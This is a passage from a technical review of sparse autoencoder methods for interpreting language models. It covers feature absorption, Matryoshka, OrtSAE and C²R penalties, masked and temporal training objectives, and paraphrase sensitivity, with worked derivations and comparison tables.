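For example, a parent concept might be present on 25% of tokens and a child concept on 5%, always together with the parent. The parent could be "starts with S" and the child the word "short", although "short" is much rarer in real text. If the language model represents the two concepts as orthogonal unit vectors p and c, the activation vector is p on 20% of tokens, p + c on 5%, and zero on the rest.

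With a separate latent for each concept, the parent latent is active on 25% of tokens and the child latent on 5%. Under absorption, the child latent's decoder direction changes from c to (p + c)/√2. On a child token, this latent reconstructs the whole activation vector with a value of √2, and the parent latent stays off.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the parent latent active | 25% | 20% |
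| Tokens with the child latent active | 5% | 5% |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| L1 cost on a child token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption can also be partial. If the child latent takes over a share δ of the parent's contribution, the parent latent's value on a child token drops to 1 − δ, and the L1 cost of that token is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

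The slope of this penalty, −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), is negative for every δ, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. The proof in *A is for Absorption* lets the child's decoder vector grow longer, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. With unit-length decoder columns, it falls by less. Under TopK, full absorption instead frees one of the k places, which another latent can use to lower the reconstruction error.

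A one-layer encoder can easily compute the absorbed code. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, the latent's value is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is present. Absorption is therefore recognisable in the weights, because the parent latent's encoder direction has a negative component along the child's direction and the child latent's decoder direction has a positive component along the parent's.

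*A is for Absorption* trained an autoencoder with four latents on four synthetic features, using the same frequencies of 25% and 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with the most common one, the autoencoder learned the absorbed dictionary. Absorption also occurred when the parent's strength varied. The parent latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 at child tokens, and it switched off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still lost about a third of its value on tokens that had both. A BatchTopK autoencoder absorbed the parent too.

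The same pressure to activate fewer latents can merge independent concepts, which researchers call feature composition. For example, an autoencoder with spare latents can represent a red square with one "red square" latent instead of using "red" and "square" together. Larger dictionaries make all of these faults more likely because they have room for more specialised latents.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

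To detect absorption, you need to know whether a concept applies to each token, so *A is for Absorption* uses the first letter of a word as its concept. It gives Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, and records the activation vector at that word. It then trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) on these vectors for each letter.

The next step is to find the latents that represent the letter. The search starts with the most useful latent and adds more as long as each addition raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Allowing several latents accommodates harmless splitting, such as one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. The analysis then focuses on words that the probe classifies correctly even though none of the letter's latents activate.

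For these words, the researchers estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect exceeds the next by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

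In one autoencoder from the Gemma Scope collection, the latent for words that start with S has an F1 score of 0.81 but misses "short", because a latent for that word has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it had no significant effect.

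Every autoencoder in the study had some absorption, and those with more latents or a lower L0 had more. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure ignores cases where the main latent stays weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer. The paper describes a variant that works at any layer, which uses each latent's contribution along the probe direction instead of testing the model's behaviour. Later papers report absorption at layer 20, so they presumably use something similar. Their rates are less comparable between papers than within one.

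### Matryoshka autoencoders

Absorption is free in the example because the parent and child latents always reconstruct the input together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this freedom. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The reconstruction from the first s latents is

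x̂(s) = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₛdₛ

and the loss adds up the errors for all the chosen sizes:

Σₛ ‖x − x̂(s)‖²

plus the usual term that revives dead latents. Their main autoencoder has 65,536 latents and uses five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the smallest group contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On a child token, whose activation is p + c, the small group has an error of 1 if the parent latent stays on, because only c is unexplained. If the child latent absorbs the parent, no latent in the small group is active and the error is 2. Absorption is now penalized, but only because the two latents first appear in groups of different sizes. If both first appeared in the last group, absorption would be penalized no more than before.

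The small group also creates a new fault because it has no child latent, so tilting the parent latent towards the child lowers the group's error. In the example, with one latent in the small group and equal weight on both errors, the total error is lowest when the parent latent tilts about 7 degrees towards c. Researchers call this feature hedging, and *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a reason to look for another method.

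Bussmann and colleagues first show the benefit on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general female-word latent that still activated on both names.

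They then trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Automated interpretability scores were about the same. Matryoshka did much better than the six other architectures at spurious correlation removal. This test deletes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier of professions improves. Matryoshka's scores on it mostly held steady or rose as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other architectures often fell. Matryoshka had no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, and did slightly worse on them at high L0.

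The strength of the effect depends on the number and weight of the groups. Using three groups instead of five improved the language model's loss but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but considerably worsened the model's loss and interpretability scores. In short runs, weighting each group in proportion to the latents it adds brought the model's loss close to BatchTopK's but also increased absorption. These settings therefore adjust the trade-off without removing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the ordering also doesn't ensure that another run will learn the same general latents.

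### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

Absorption makes decoder directions more similar. In the example, p and c have a cosine of 0, but p and (p + c)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71. OrtSAE penalises such overlap directly by adding

γ × average over i of (largest cosine between dᵢ and any other decoder direction)²

The penalty acts only on each latent's most similar neighbour, so a latent can overlap moderately with many others without extra penalty. Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so at each step Korznikov and colleagues divide the latents at random into eight chunks of 8,192 and look for neighbours only within a chunk. A similar pair lands in the same chunk about one time in eight, which is often enough over a long run. They add the penalty to BatchTopK with γ = 0.25. Computing it only every fifth step, with γ five times larger, works as well and reduces the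 added computation.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 70, OrtSAE lowered the absorption rate by 0.17, or 65%, compared with BatchTopK. The same comparison at layer 20 of two models shows where it stands in relation to Matryoshka:

| Model | Method | Explained variance | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
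| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE keeps most of the explained variance that Matryoshka loses, but it removes only around half of the absorption, while Matryoshka removes 85% or more.

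Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE directions overlap less and are harder to break down into shared parts, which they test by training another sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions. Both results are weaker evidence than the absorption rate, because the penalty optimises them almost directly. A dictionary of 65,536 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would be useless, yet its average nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.09, lower than OrtSAE's 0.11. The examples are more persuasive. A BatchTopK latent that activates only on "Queen" is close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

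Two related penalties have other aims. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) want to change one latent without disturbing the effects of others, so they penalise the sum of squared overlaps between all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents. Their theory bounds the side effects of such a change by the average squared cosine between decoder directions, so less overlap means a tighter bound. They fine-tuned an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with penalty weights of up to 0.0001. These weights are stronger than they look because the penalty sums over about 524,000 pairs. The autoencoder without the penalty had the most overlap, and accuracy on school-level maths problems did not fall significantly as the weight rose. However, they had also fine-tuned the language model to work with the fixed dictionary, so the result doesn't show that nearly orthogonal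 directions suit the original model.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) penalise overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. If that overlap is zero, the second latent's output does not activate the first. They are unsure whether this gives cleaner concepts, though it prevented most dead latents. Their design adds a stronger protection by giving each general latent its own small autoencoder for specific cases, which runs only when the general latent is active. A specific latent therefore can't replace the general latent above it, although a different general latent still could.

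The restricted isometry penalty, which serves mainly to make latents recur across seeds, also limits overlap.

### C²R: a penalty across the batch

L1 and L0 are computed token by token, so they don't change when two latents divide a concept's tokens between them. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on four tokens. If one latent represents it on all four, the total L1 is 4 and four latent values are nonzero. Both totals are the same if two identical latents each represent it on two of the tokens.

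*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each latent across the batch. Let Zᵢ be the list of latent i's values on all tokens in the batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. One latent with value 1 on all four tokens gives √4 = 2, while two latents with value 1 on two tokens each give √2 + √2, about 2.83, so splitting the concept increases the penalty.

Applied to every pair of latents, this penalty would also merge unrelated concepts. C²R therefore pairs each latent i only with its nearest decoder neighbour j, and weights the pair by its squared similarity:

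λ × average over i of ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρᵢ is the cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ, or zero if the cosine is negative. Latents whose decoder directions are at right angles incur no penalty. When the directions are similar, training can lower the penalty by reducing the latents' activity or by turning their directions apart. Turning them apart resembles OrtSAE, except that the pressure is stronger on latents that activate often and strongly. A rare latent that is still forming gets less pressure, which Jin and colleagues regard as an advantage.

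### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the only method in their comparison with a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, subject to a condition. The guarantee concerns the sum of the two norms for one parent latent and one child latent, before any weighting by similarity. Write A for the parent's energy (the sum of its squared strengths) on tokens without the child, and P for its energy on tokens with the child. C is the energy of the residual, meaning the part of the child that is not the parent. Let α be the leak, the share of the parent's contribution on child tokens that has moved to the child latent. The sum of the norms is

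√(A + (1 − α)²P) + √(α²P + C)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

α / √(α²P + C) = (1 − α) / √(A + (1 − α)²P)

After squaring both sides and multiplying out, the terms that contain P cancel. What remains is α²A = (1 − α)²C, so the minimum is at

α = 1 / (1 + √(A/C))

This is the same threshold that the paper derives as its condition: the penalty rises with the leak only above it. Below the threshold, the penalty falls as the leak grows. A perfectly separated pair, with α = 0, is therefore never at the minimum. (The paper's equation for the child latent's direction appears to have α and 1 − α swapped. Its verbal definition and its table of latent values both fit the version used here.)

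Jin and colleagues measured A/C in trained autoencoders and found a median of 81.56, which puts the minimum at a leak of about 0.10. They also report that 88.1% of absorption pairs meet the condition. The norms reduce the leak in those pairs, though towards the threshold rather than to zero, and increase it in the other 11.9%.

The paper also cites the frequencies of 25% and 5% as evidence that A is much larger than C. Those numbers are settings from the synthetic experiment in *A is for Absorption*, not measurements of a language model, and they don't give a large ratio. In a batch of 100 tokens, A is 20 and both P and C are 5, so A/C is only 4, and the sum of the norms is smallest at a substantial leak of one third. The sum is 7.07 there, compared with 7.24 with no leak and 7.63 with full absorption.

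Weighting by similarity changes this, because if p and c are at right angles, both ρ and the whole C²R term are zero when nothing leaks. In the example, this outweighs the dip in the norms, so the complete term is lowest at zero leak. The pressure towards full separation therefore comes from the orthogonality that C²R shares with OrtSAE. This pressure weakens as the leak approaches zero, because a squared cosine hardly changes near zero, so even a slight opposing pressure can leave some absorption in place. Together the two parts should limit absorption without removing it, as the experiments found.

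### How the three methods compare

Jin and colleagues trained all their main autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. C²R, OrtSAE and Matryoshka all built on BatchTopK. C²R had a weight of 5 and used the same chunks as OrtSAE, with an update every five steps. For an L0 of 100 they ran five seeds per method and give 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Output score |
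|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 |

The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a vector of zeros scores 0.

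Matryoshka's absorption rate in these runs is clearly lower than C²R's, although the paper's text describes C²R's as the best. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of the two has the lower rate. It also shows little about splitting, because even BatchTopK needed only 1.10 latents per letter, which left little room for improvement.

C²R outperformed OrtSAE more consistently in single runs in other settings. It had less absorption than OrtSAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with twice as much training data, with a different dataset, and on two larger models. On Llama-3-8B, the absorption rates were 0.041 for C²R, 0.098 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest rate, at 0.002, but even BatchTopK had only 0.007. Matryoshka had the lowest rate in the other settings. It also had the highest score for spurious correlation removal,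 at 0.117, compared with 0.105 for C²R, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for BatchTopK.

C²R can be added to other methods. Adding it to a plain TopK autoencoder lowered the absorption rate from 0.268 to 0.075. Adding it to OrtSAE lowered the rate only from 0.061 to 0.052, as one would expect if C²R and OrtSAE do much the same thing.

The ablations changed one part of C²R at a time, with one run each:

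| Version | Absorption rate | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, without C²R | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.960 |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.294 | 0.963 |
| Weight 1 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.963 |
| Weight 5 | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Weight 10 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.952 |
| All pairs instead of nearest neighbours | 0.026 | 0.566 | 0.944 |
| No weighting by similarity | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.844 |

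A weight of 5 was the largest that did not harm the output score. The absorption rate should not be the only criterion. The versions in the last two rows had less absorption than standard C²R, but their latents overlapped more than those of BatchTopK, and the version without similarity weighting badly damaged the model's predictions. That version also had the highest automated interpretability score in the table, 0.987 compared with 0.924 for standard C²R.

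OrtSAE had more dead latents than the others, 4.6% against 0.9% for C²R and 0.1% or less for Matryoshka and BatchTopK. In the original OrtSAE paper, Korznikov and colleagues counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every BatchTopK latent was below 0.2. They found that 9% of OrtSAE latents were new relative to BatchTopK, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents were new relative to OrtSAE. A random direction would usually pass this test, so some of the 9% may be dead latents rather than new concepts.

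### Are real features orthogonal?

OrtSAE and C²R treat similar decoder directions as a sign of a fault. This is right in the example, where p and c are orthogonal by assumption, but less clear for a language model. If the model uses superposition, its features cannot all be orthogonal, and representing related concepts with similar directions might be useful.

Muchane and colleagues build on evidence that language models represent a specific concept as its parent concept plus a difference, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The full direction for "corgi" should therefore overlap with the direction for "dog". An orthogonal dictionary can still represent this by using one latent for "dog" and another for the difference. But the second latent doesn't represent "corgi" by itself, so steering with it alone would add the difference without adding the "dog"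 direction.

Different breeds are a harder case. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes that features are orthogonal across levels of a hierarchy but not within a level. Its autoencoder chooses latents one at a time, each explaining what the previous ones left over. This favours orthogonality between latents that are active together on a token, but lets two similar breeds have similar directions. OrtSAE and C²R push those directions apart even if the breeds never occur together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

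The answer also depends on how one measures angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds approximate orthogonality after rescaling the activation space according to the dictionary. Two directions can be orthogonal by that measure and still overlap by ordinary cosine similarity, which OrtSAE and C²R penalise.

Very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well, so the small loss in explained variance under OrtSAE does not settle the question. In practice, most of the absorbing latents that *A is for Absorption* found had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe, compared with 0.71 in the worked example. A penalty on squared cosines should barely affect overlaps that small, yet absorption still falls under these penalties, and the two-direction picture doesn't explain why.

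Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders can preserve a hierarchy without a special penalty. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that sparse autoencoders trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, recovered features at each level of a hierarchy. However, the general latents may still have gaps even when every level has a latent.

### The cost in reconstruction

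Reducing absorption at a fixed L0 should worsen reconstruction somewhat, because an autoencoder that has to keep the parent latent on has fewer active latents left for everything else. In the example, separate latents need an average L0 of 0.30, while absorption needs 0.25.

For Matryoshka the loss is 2 to 5 percentage points of explained variance, but the effect on the language model is smaller than this suggests. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured the model's prediction loss with each reconstruction in place of the activations:

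| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 70 | L0 = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 2.453 | 2.453 | 2.453 |
| BatchTopK | 2.562 | 2.531 | 2.502 |
| Matryoshka | 2.579 | 2.532 | 2.503 |
| OrtSAE | 2.565 | 2.532 | 2.502 |

At an L0 of 70 or more, the three are practically equal. The variance that Matryoshka loses seems to matter little to later layers. Jin and colleagues report only C²R's effects on the model's output, so it is unclear how much C²R lowers explained variance.

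Bussmann and colleagues estimate that a Matryoshka SAE with five nested groups takes about 50% longer to train. Korznikov and colleagues measured 15% extra training time for Matryoshka, and 4% to 11% for OrtSAE when it applies its penalty every fifth step. C²R takes slightly longer to train than OrtSAE.

Matryoshka has the best record when the goal is general latents without gaps, for instance to detect every case of a behaviour, provided that L0 is not very low. C²R is the better choice when output fidelity at a given L0 matters most or when the order of the latents should carry no meaning, though it is then necessary to check that distinct but related concepts have kept their own latents. OrtSAE is simpler to implement than C²R and nearly as effective in the five-seed comparison, but it produces more dead latents. Masking tokens during training also reduces absorption, although its main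 purpose is consistency across versions of a text.

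## Training for consistency across views of the same text

The objectives so far use only one version of each text. A consistency objective adds a second version, called a view, and rewards the autoencoder for representing both in the same way. The latents should then follow what the two views share, such as a topic, and respond less to what differs, such as the choice of words. (C²R also compares activity across a batch, but the tokens in that batch are unrelated.)

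### Agreement and collapse

The first step is to choose views that share the content the latents should capture, for example a sentence and its paraphrase, or two neighbouring tokens. The language model reads both, and the encoder turns the two activation vectors into codes z and z′. The loss then gains a penalty on their difference, such as λ‖z − z′‖². Something else in the loss has to keep the codes for different content apart, because the penalty is zero in both of these cases:

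| Code for a recipe and for its paraphrase | Code for a bank statement and for its paraphrase | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, the code has collapsed to the same value for every text, so it carries no information. Collapse also happens in practice. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the only training objective was a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases of the same question, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

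The reconstruction loss helps prevent the codes from collapsing to a constant. Suppose the activation vectors are (1, 0) for the recipe and (0, 1) for the statement. Separate codes can reconstruct both exactly. A constant code gives the same reconstruction for both, and the best single reconstruction is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 on each. Complete collapse therefore increases the total loss unless λ is very large. But if the consistency penalty covers only some of the latents, those can become constant while the others reconstruct the activations.

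Contrastive negatives are the other protection. The loss compares each code with its partner's code and with the codes of unrelated texts, and it is low only if the partner is the most similar. With cosine similarity s, the loss for the recipe is

−log [ exp s(recipe, its paraphrase) / (exp s(recipe, its paraphrase) + exp s(recipe, statement's paraphrase)) ]

This is −log(e/(e + 1)), about 0.31, for the separate codes and −log(½), about 0.69, for the constant codes, so collapse now raises the loss. Translation research uses both protections. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) notes that a loss that only pulls translation pairs together would cause collapse, and that training on translation at the same time counteracts this.

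Even without collapse, a squared penalty weakens whatever differs between the views. Suppose a detail of strength 1 appears in only one view, and a latent represents it with the value u. The loss is

(1 − u)² + λu²

which is lowest at u = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the latent has half its proper value. This resembles the shrinkage from an L1 penalty, except that content present equally in both views keeps its full strength.

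### Three designs that look alike

Papers describe three different objectives in terms of consistency and robustness. We can compare them by writing the activation vectors of two views as s + a and s + b, where s is the content the views share and a and b are the details specific to each.

| Design | What training minimises | What happens to the detail a |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | The reconstruction error on altered text | It counts as much as s |
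| Agreement term | The reconstruction error on each view, plus a penalty on the difference between their codes | It stays, but weaker |
| Cross-reconstruction | The error in reconstructing s + b from the code for s + a | It disappears, unless it helps to predict b |

Only the agreement term compares two codes directly. Methods with this term usually also train on the second view, so a gain could come from the more varied text alone. A fair test therefore includes a version trained on the same views without the term.

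### Masked tokens

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give each token a 30% chance of being replaced by the string "..." before the language model processes the text. The autoencoder then trains on the resulting activation vectors with its ordinary loss. It never receives the original and masked versions as a pair.

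Masking parts of the text is meant to reduce absorption by separating concepts that usually occur together. This makes sense for concepts linked by context, such as a topic and a typical phrase. It explains less about the first-letter test, because "short" starts with S in any context, and masking the word removes both the concept of "short" and the concept of starting with S.

The experiments used Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. The absorption score below runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less absorption. Each cell gives the value without masking, then with masking.

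| Model | L0 | Absorption score | Explained variance (%) | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 72.2 → 71.3 | 73.5 → 75.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 77.4 → 76.9 | 75.1 → 77.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 77.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 87.8 → 88.8 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 53.5 → 53.1 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
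| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 59.0 → 59.4 | 73.3 → 77.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 64.5 → 64.8 | 74.7 → 74.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 69.9 → 71.1 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Absorption fell at every L0 on Pythia but only at the two lowest values on Gemma, where probing improved clearly at just one. Narayanaswamy and colleagues give no error bars, and the Gemma results change by about a point in either direction, so small differences in this table may be noise. Scores for spurious correlation removal rose from 8.4 to 20.2 on Pythia at an L0 of 160 but fell from 22.8 to 21.2 on Gemma at an L0 of 20.

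The most useful result may be on out-of-distribution data, meaning text of a different kind from the classifier's training data. At an L0 of 20, masking raised average performance across eight such datasets by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma. Classifiers that used raw activation vectors still did better. A higher masking rate continues the trade-off. On Pythia at the same L0, masking half the tokens raised the absorption score to 89.6 but lowered explained variance to 69.5%.

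*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies the same design to diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise, typically masked tokens, over many steps. It trains its autoencoders on activation vectors from all noise levels, and their latents' activations varied by less than 15% between levels. Showing that the mixed training caused this would require a comparison with an autoencoder trained at a single noise level.

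### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) treat neighbouring tokens as views of the same text. They assume that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a latent for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a latent for plural nouns should activate only on words like "plants".

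They therefore divide the dictionary. The first 20% of latents are high-level and the other 80% are low-level. The reconstruction loss is that of a Matryoshka autoencoder with two groups:

‖x − x̂(high)‖² + ‖x − x̂(all)‖²

The first error also protects the high-level latents from becoming constant. The low-level latents add what is missing.

The agreement term applies only to the high-level latents. Training loads tokens in adjacent pairs and shuffles the pairs, so that a batch contains many different texts. Let zᵢ be the high-level part of the code for the later token in pair i, and zᵢ′ the same part for the earlier token. For N pairs, the term is

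−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. Bhalla and colleagues give it a weight of 1.

Latent values are never negative, so the cosine similarity s lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far the contrastive term can fall. With 1,000 pairs, constant codes give a loss of ln 1,000, about 6.91, in each direction. Ideal codes, with a similarity of 1 to their partner and 0 to all others, still give 5.91. Bhalla and colleagues recognise that the standard contrastive loss may not suit sparse, non-negative codes and propose a linear version, which they leave for future work.

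They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on text from the Pile, a large public collection, using BatchTopK with k = 20. One of the baselines was a Matryoshka autoencoder with the same 20:80 division, which makes it a direct control for the contrastive term. The results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Explained variance | Latents alive | Jumpiness, high-level | Jumpiness, low-level | Automated interpretability score |
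|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 78% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 76% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 66% | 0.13 (all latents) | | 0.83 |

Jumpiness is the largest change in a latent's value between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activation vector and averaged over latents and texts. The contrastive term made the high-level latents less jumpy and the low-level ones jumpier. On Pythia-160M, it slightly reduced explained variance (0.94, against 0.95 for both baselines) and the interpretability score (0.81, against 0.83 and 0.85).

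The probing results matter more than the steadier latents, which are close to what the loss optimises. Bhalla and colleagues took tokens from exam questions and trained classifiers to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal autoencoder did much better than the baselines at predicting the subject and the question, and little or no worse at predicting part of speech. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. Recognising the question is also close to the training task, which rewards similar codes within a text and different codes between texts. Recognising the subject is better evidence, because training treats two questions about medicine as unrelated and pushes their codes apart.

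The ablations on Pythia-160M changed one part at a time. The table gives the change in classification accuracy, using five latents:

| Change | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random token from the previous 25 or so | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference instead of the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

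More distant tokens help the latents identify the text but not its subject, and they reduce grammatical detail. The last row also shows that reconstruction was enough to prevent complete collapse without negatives, since the share of live latents rose by 6 points and explained variance by 1. The negatives still made the codes more informative. Oddly, high-level jumpiness was 0.07 higher with the squared difference, although that penalty acts directly on changes between neighbouring tokens.

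Two applications suggest that the steadier latents are useful. In the first, Bhalla and colleagues searched a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses for latents that were more active on rejected responses. Some represented expected topics such as crime and violence, but others represented "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". Following up on the latter, they found a flaw in the data. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, partly because raters preferred a short, unhelpful answer to a long, harmful one. The Matryoshka latents that stood out in the same comparison, such as one for bicycle components, had no obvious connection to this flaw.

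They also steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 latents from each autoencoder. Temporal latents gave a better trade-off between adding the concept and keeping the text coherent, while strong steering with Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat tokens. The comparison with a public Matryoshka autoencoder was uneven, because success meant matching the latent's own description, and that autoencoder's latents had narrower descriptions, which are harder to match.

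The method doesn't reduce absorption: the rate was 0.28 for the Temporal autoencoder and 0.25 for Matryoshka, a difference well within the spread across letters. According to the paper's text, Temporal autoencoders split concepts over fewer latents, but its table shows slightly more, 2.19 against 1.96. Training also needs a second activation vector for every token, so only smaller batches fit in the same memory. The original paper has little evidence on larger models, since its only run on an 8-billion-parameter model stopped after 20% of training and was checked only visually.

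*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study reinforcement learning, because a line of reasoning extends over many tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the method's two fixed groups with latents that carry their state from token to token, so each can learn its own timescale.

### Agreement between paraphrases

Neighbouring tokens share a topic, but paraphrases test more directly whether a latent follows meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewords a text that activates it. In TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, latents that were active on at least half of the activation vectors almost always stayed active. Latents that were active on 0.5% to 5% of them did worse as k rose:

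| | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference. The second row suggests that the cause is the gap between the values just above and just below TopK's cutoff. This gap is smaller at higher k, so a slight change in wording can swap one latent for another. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

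Huang and colleagues add a loss term that encourages agreement in rank. It trains latents that are active on the original text to rank above their closest competitors on the paraphrase, which are the latents just below the cutoff for being active. A latent's value can still differ between the two texts. The term raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on texts not used to design or tune it, while reconstruction and the share of live latents stayed close to the baseline.

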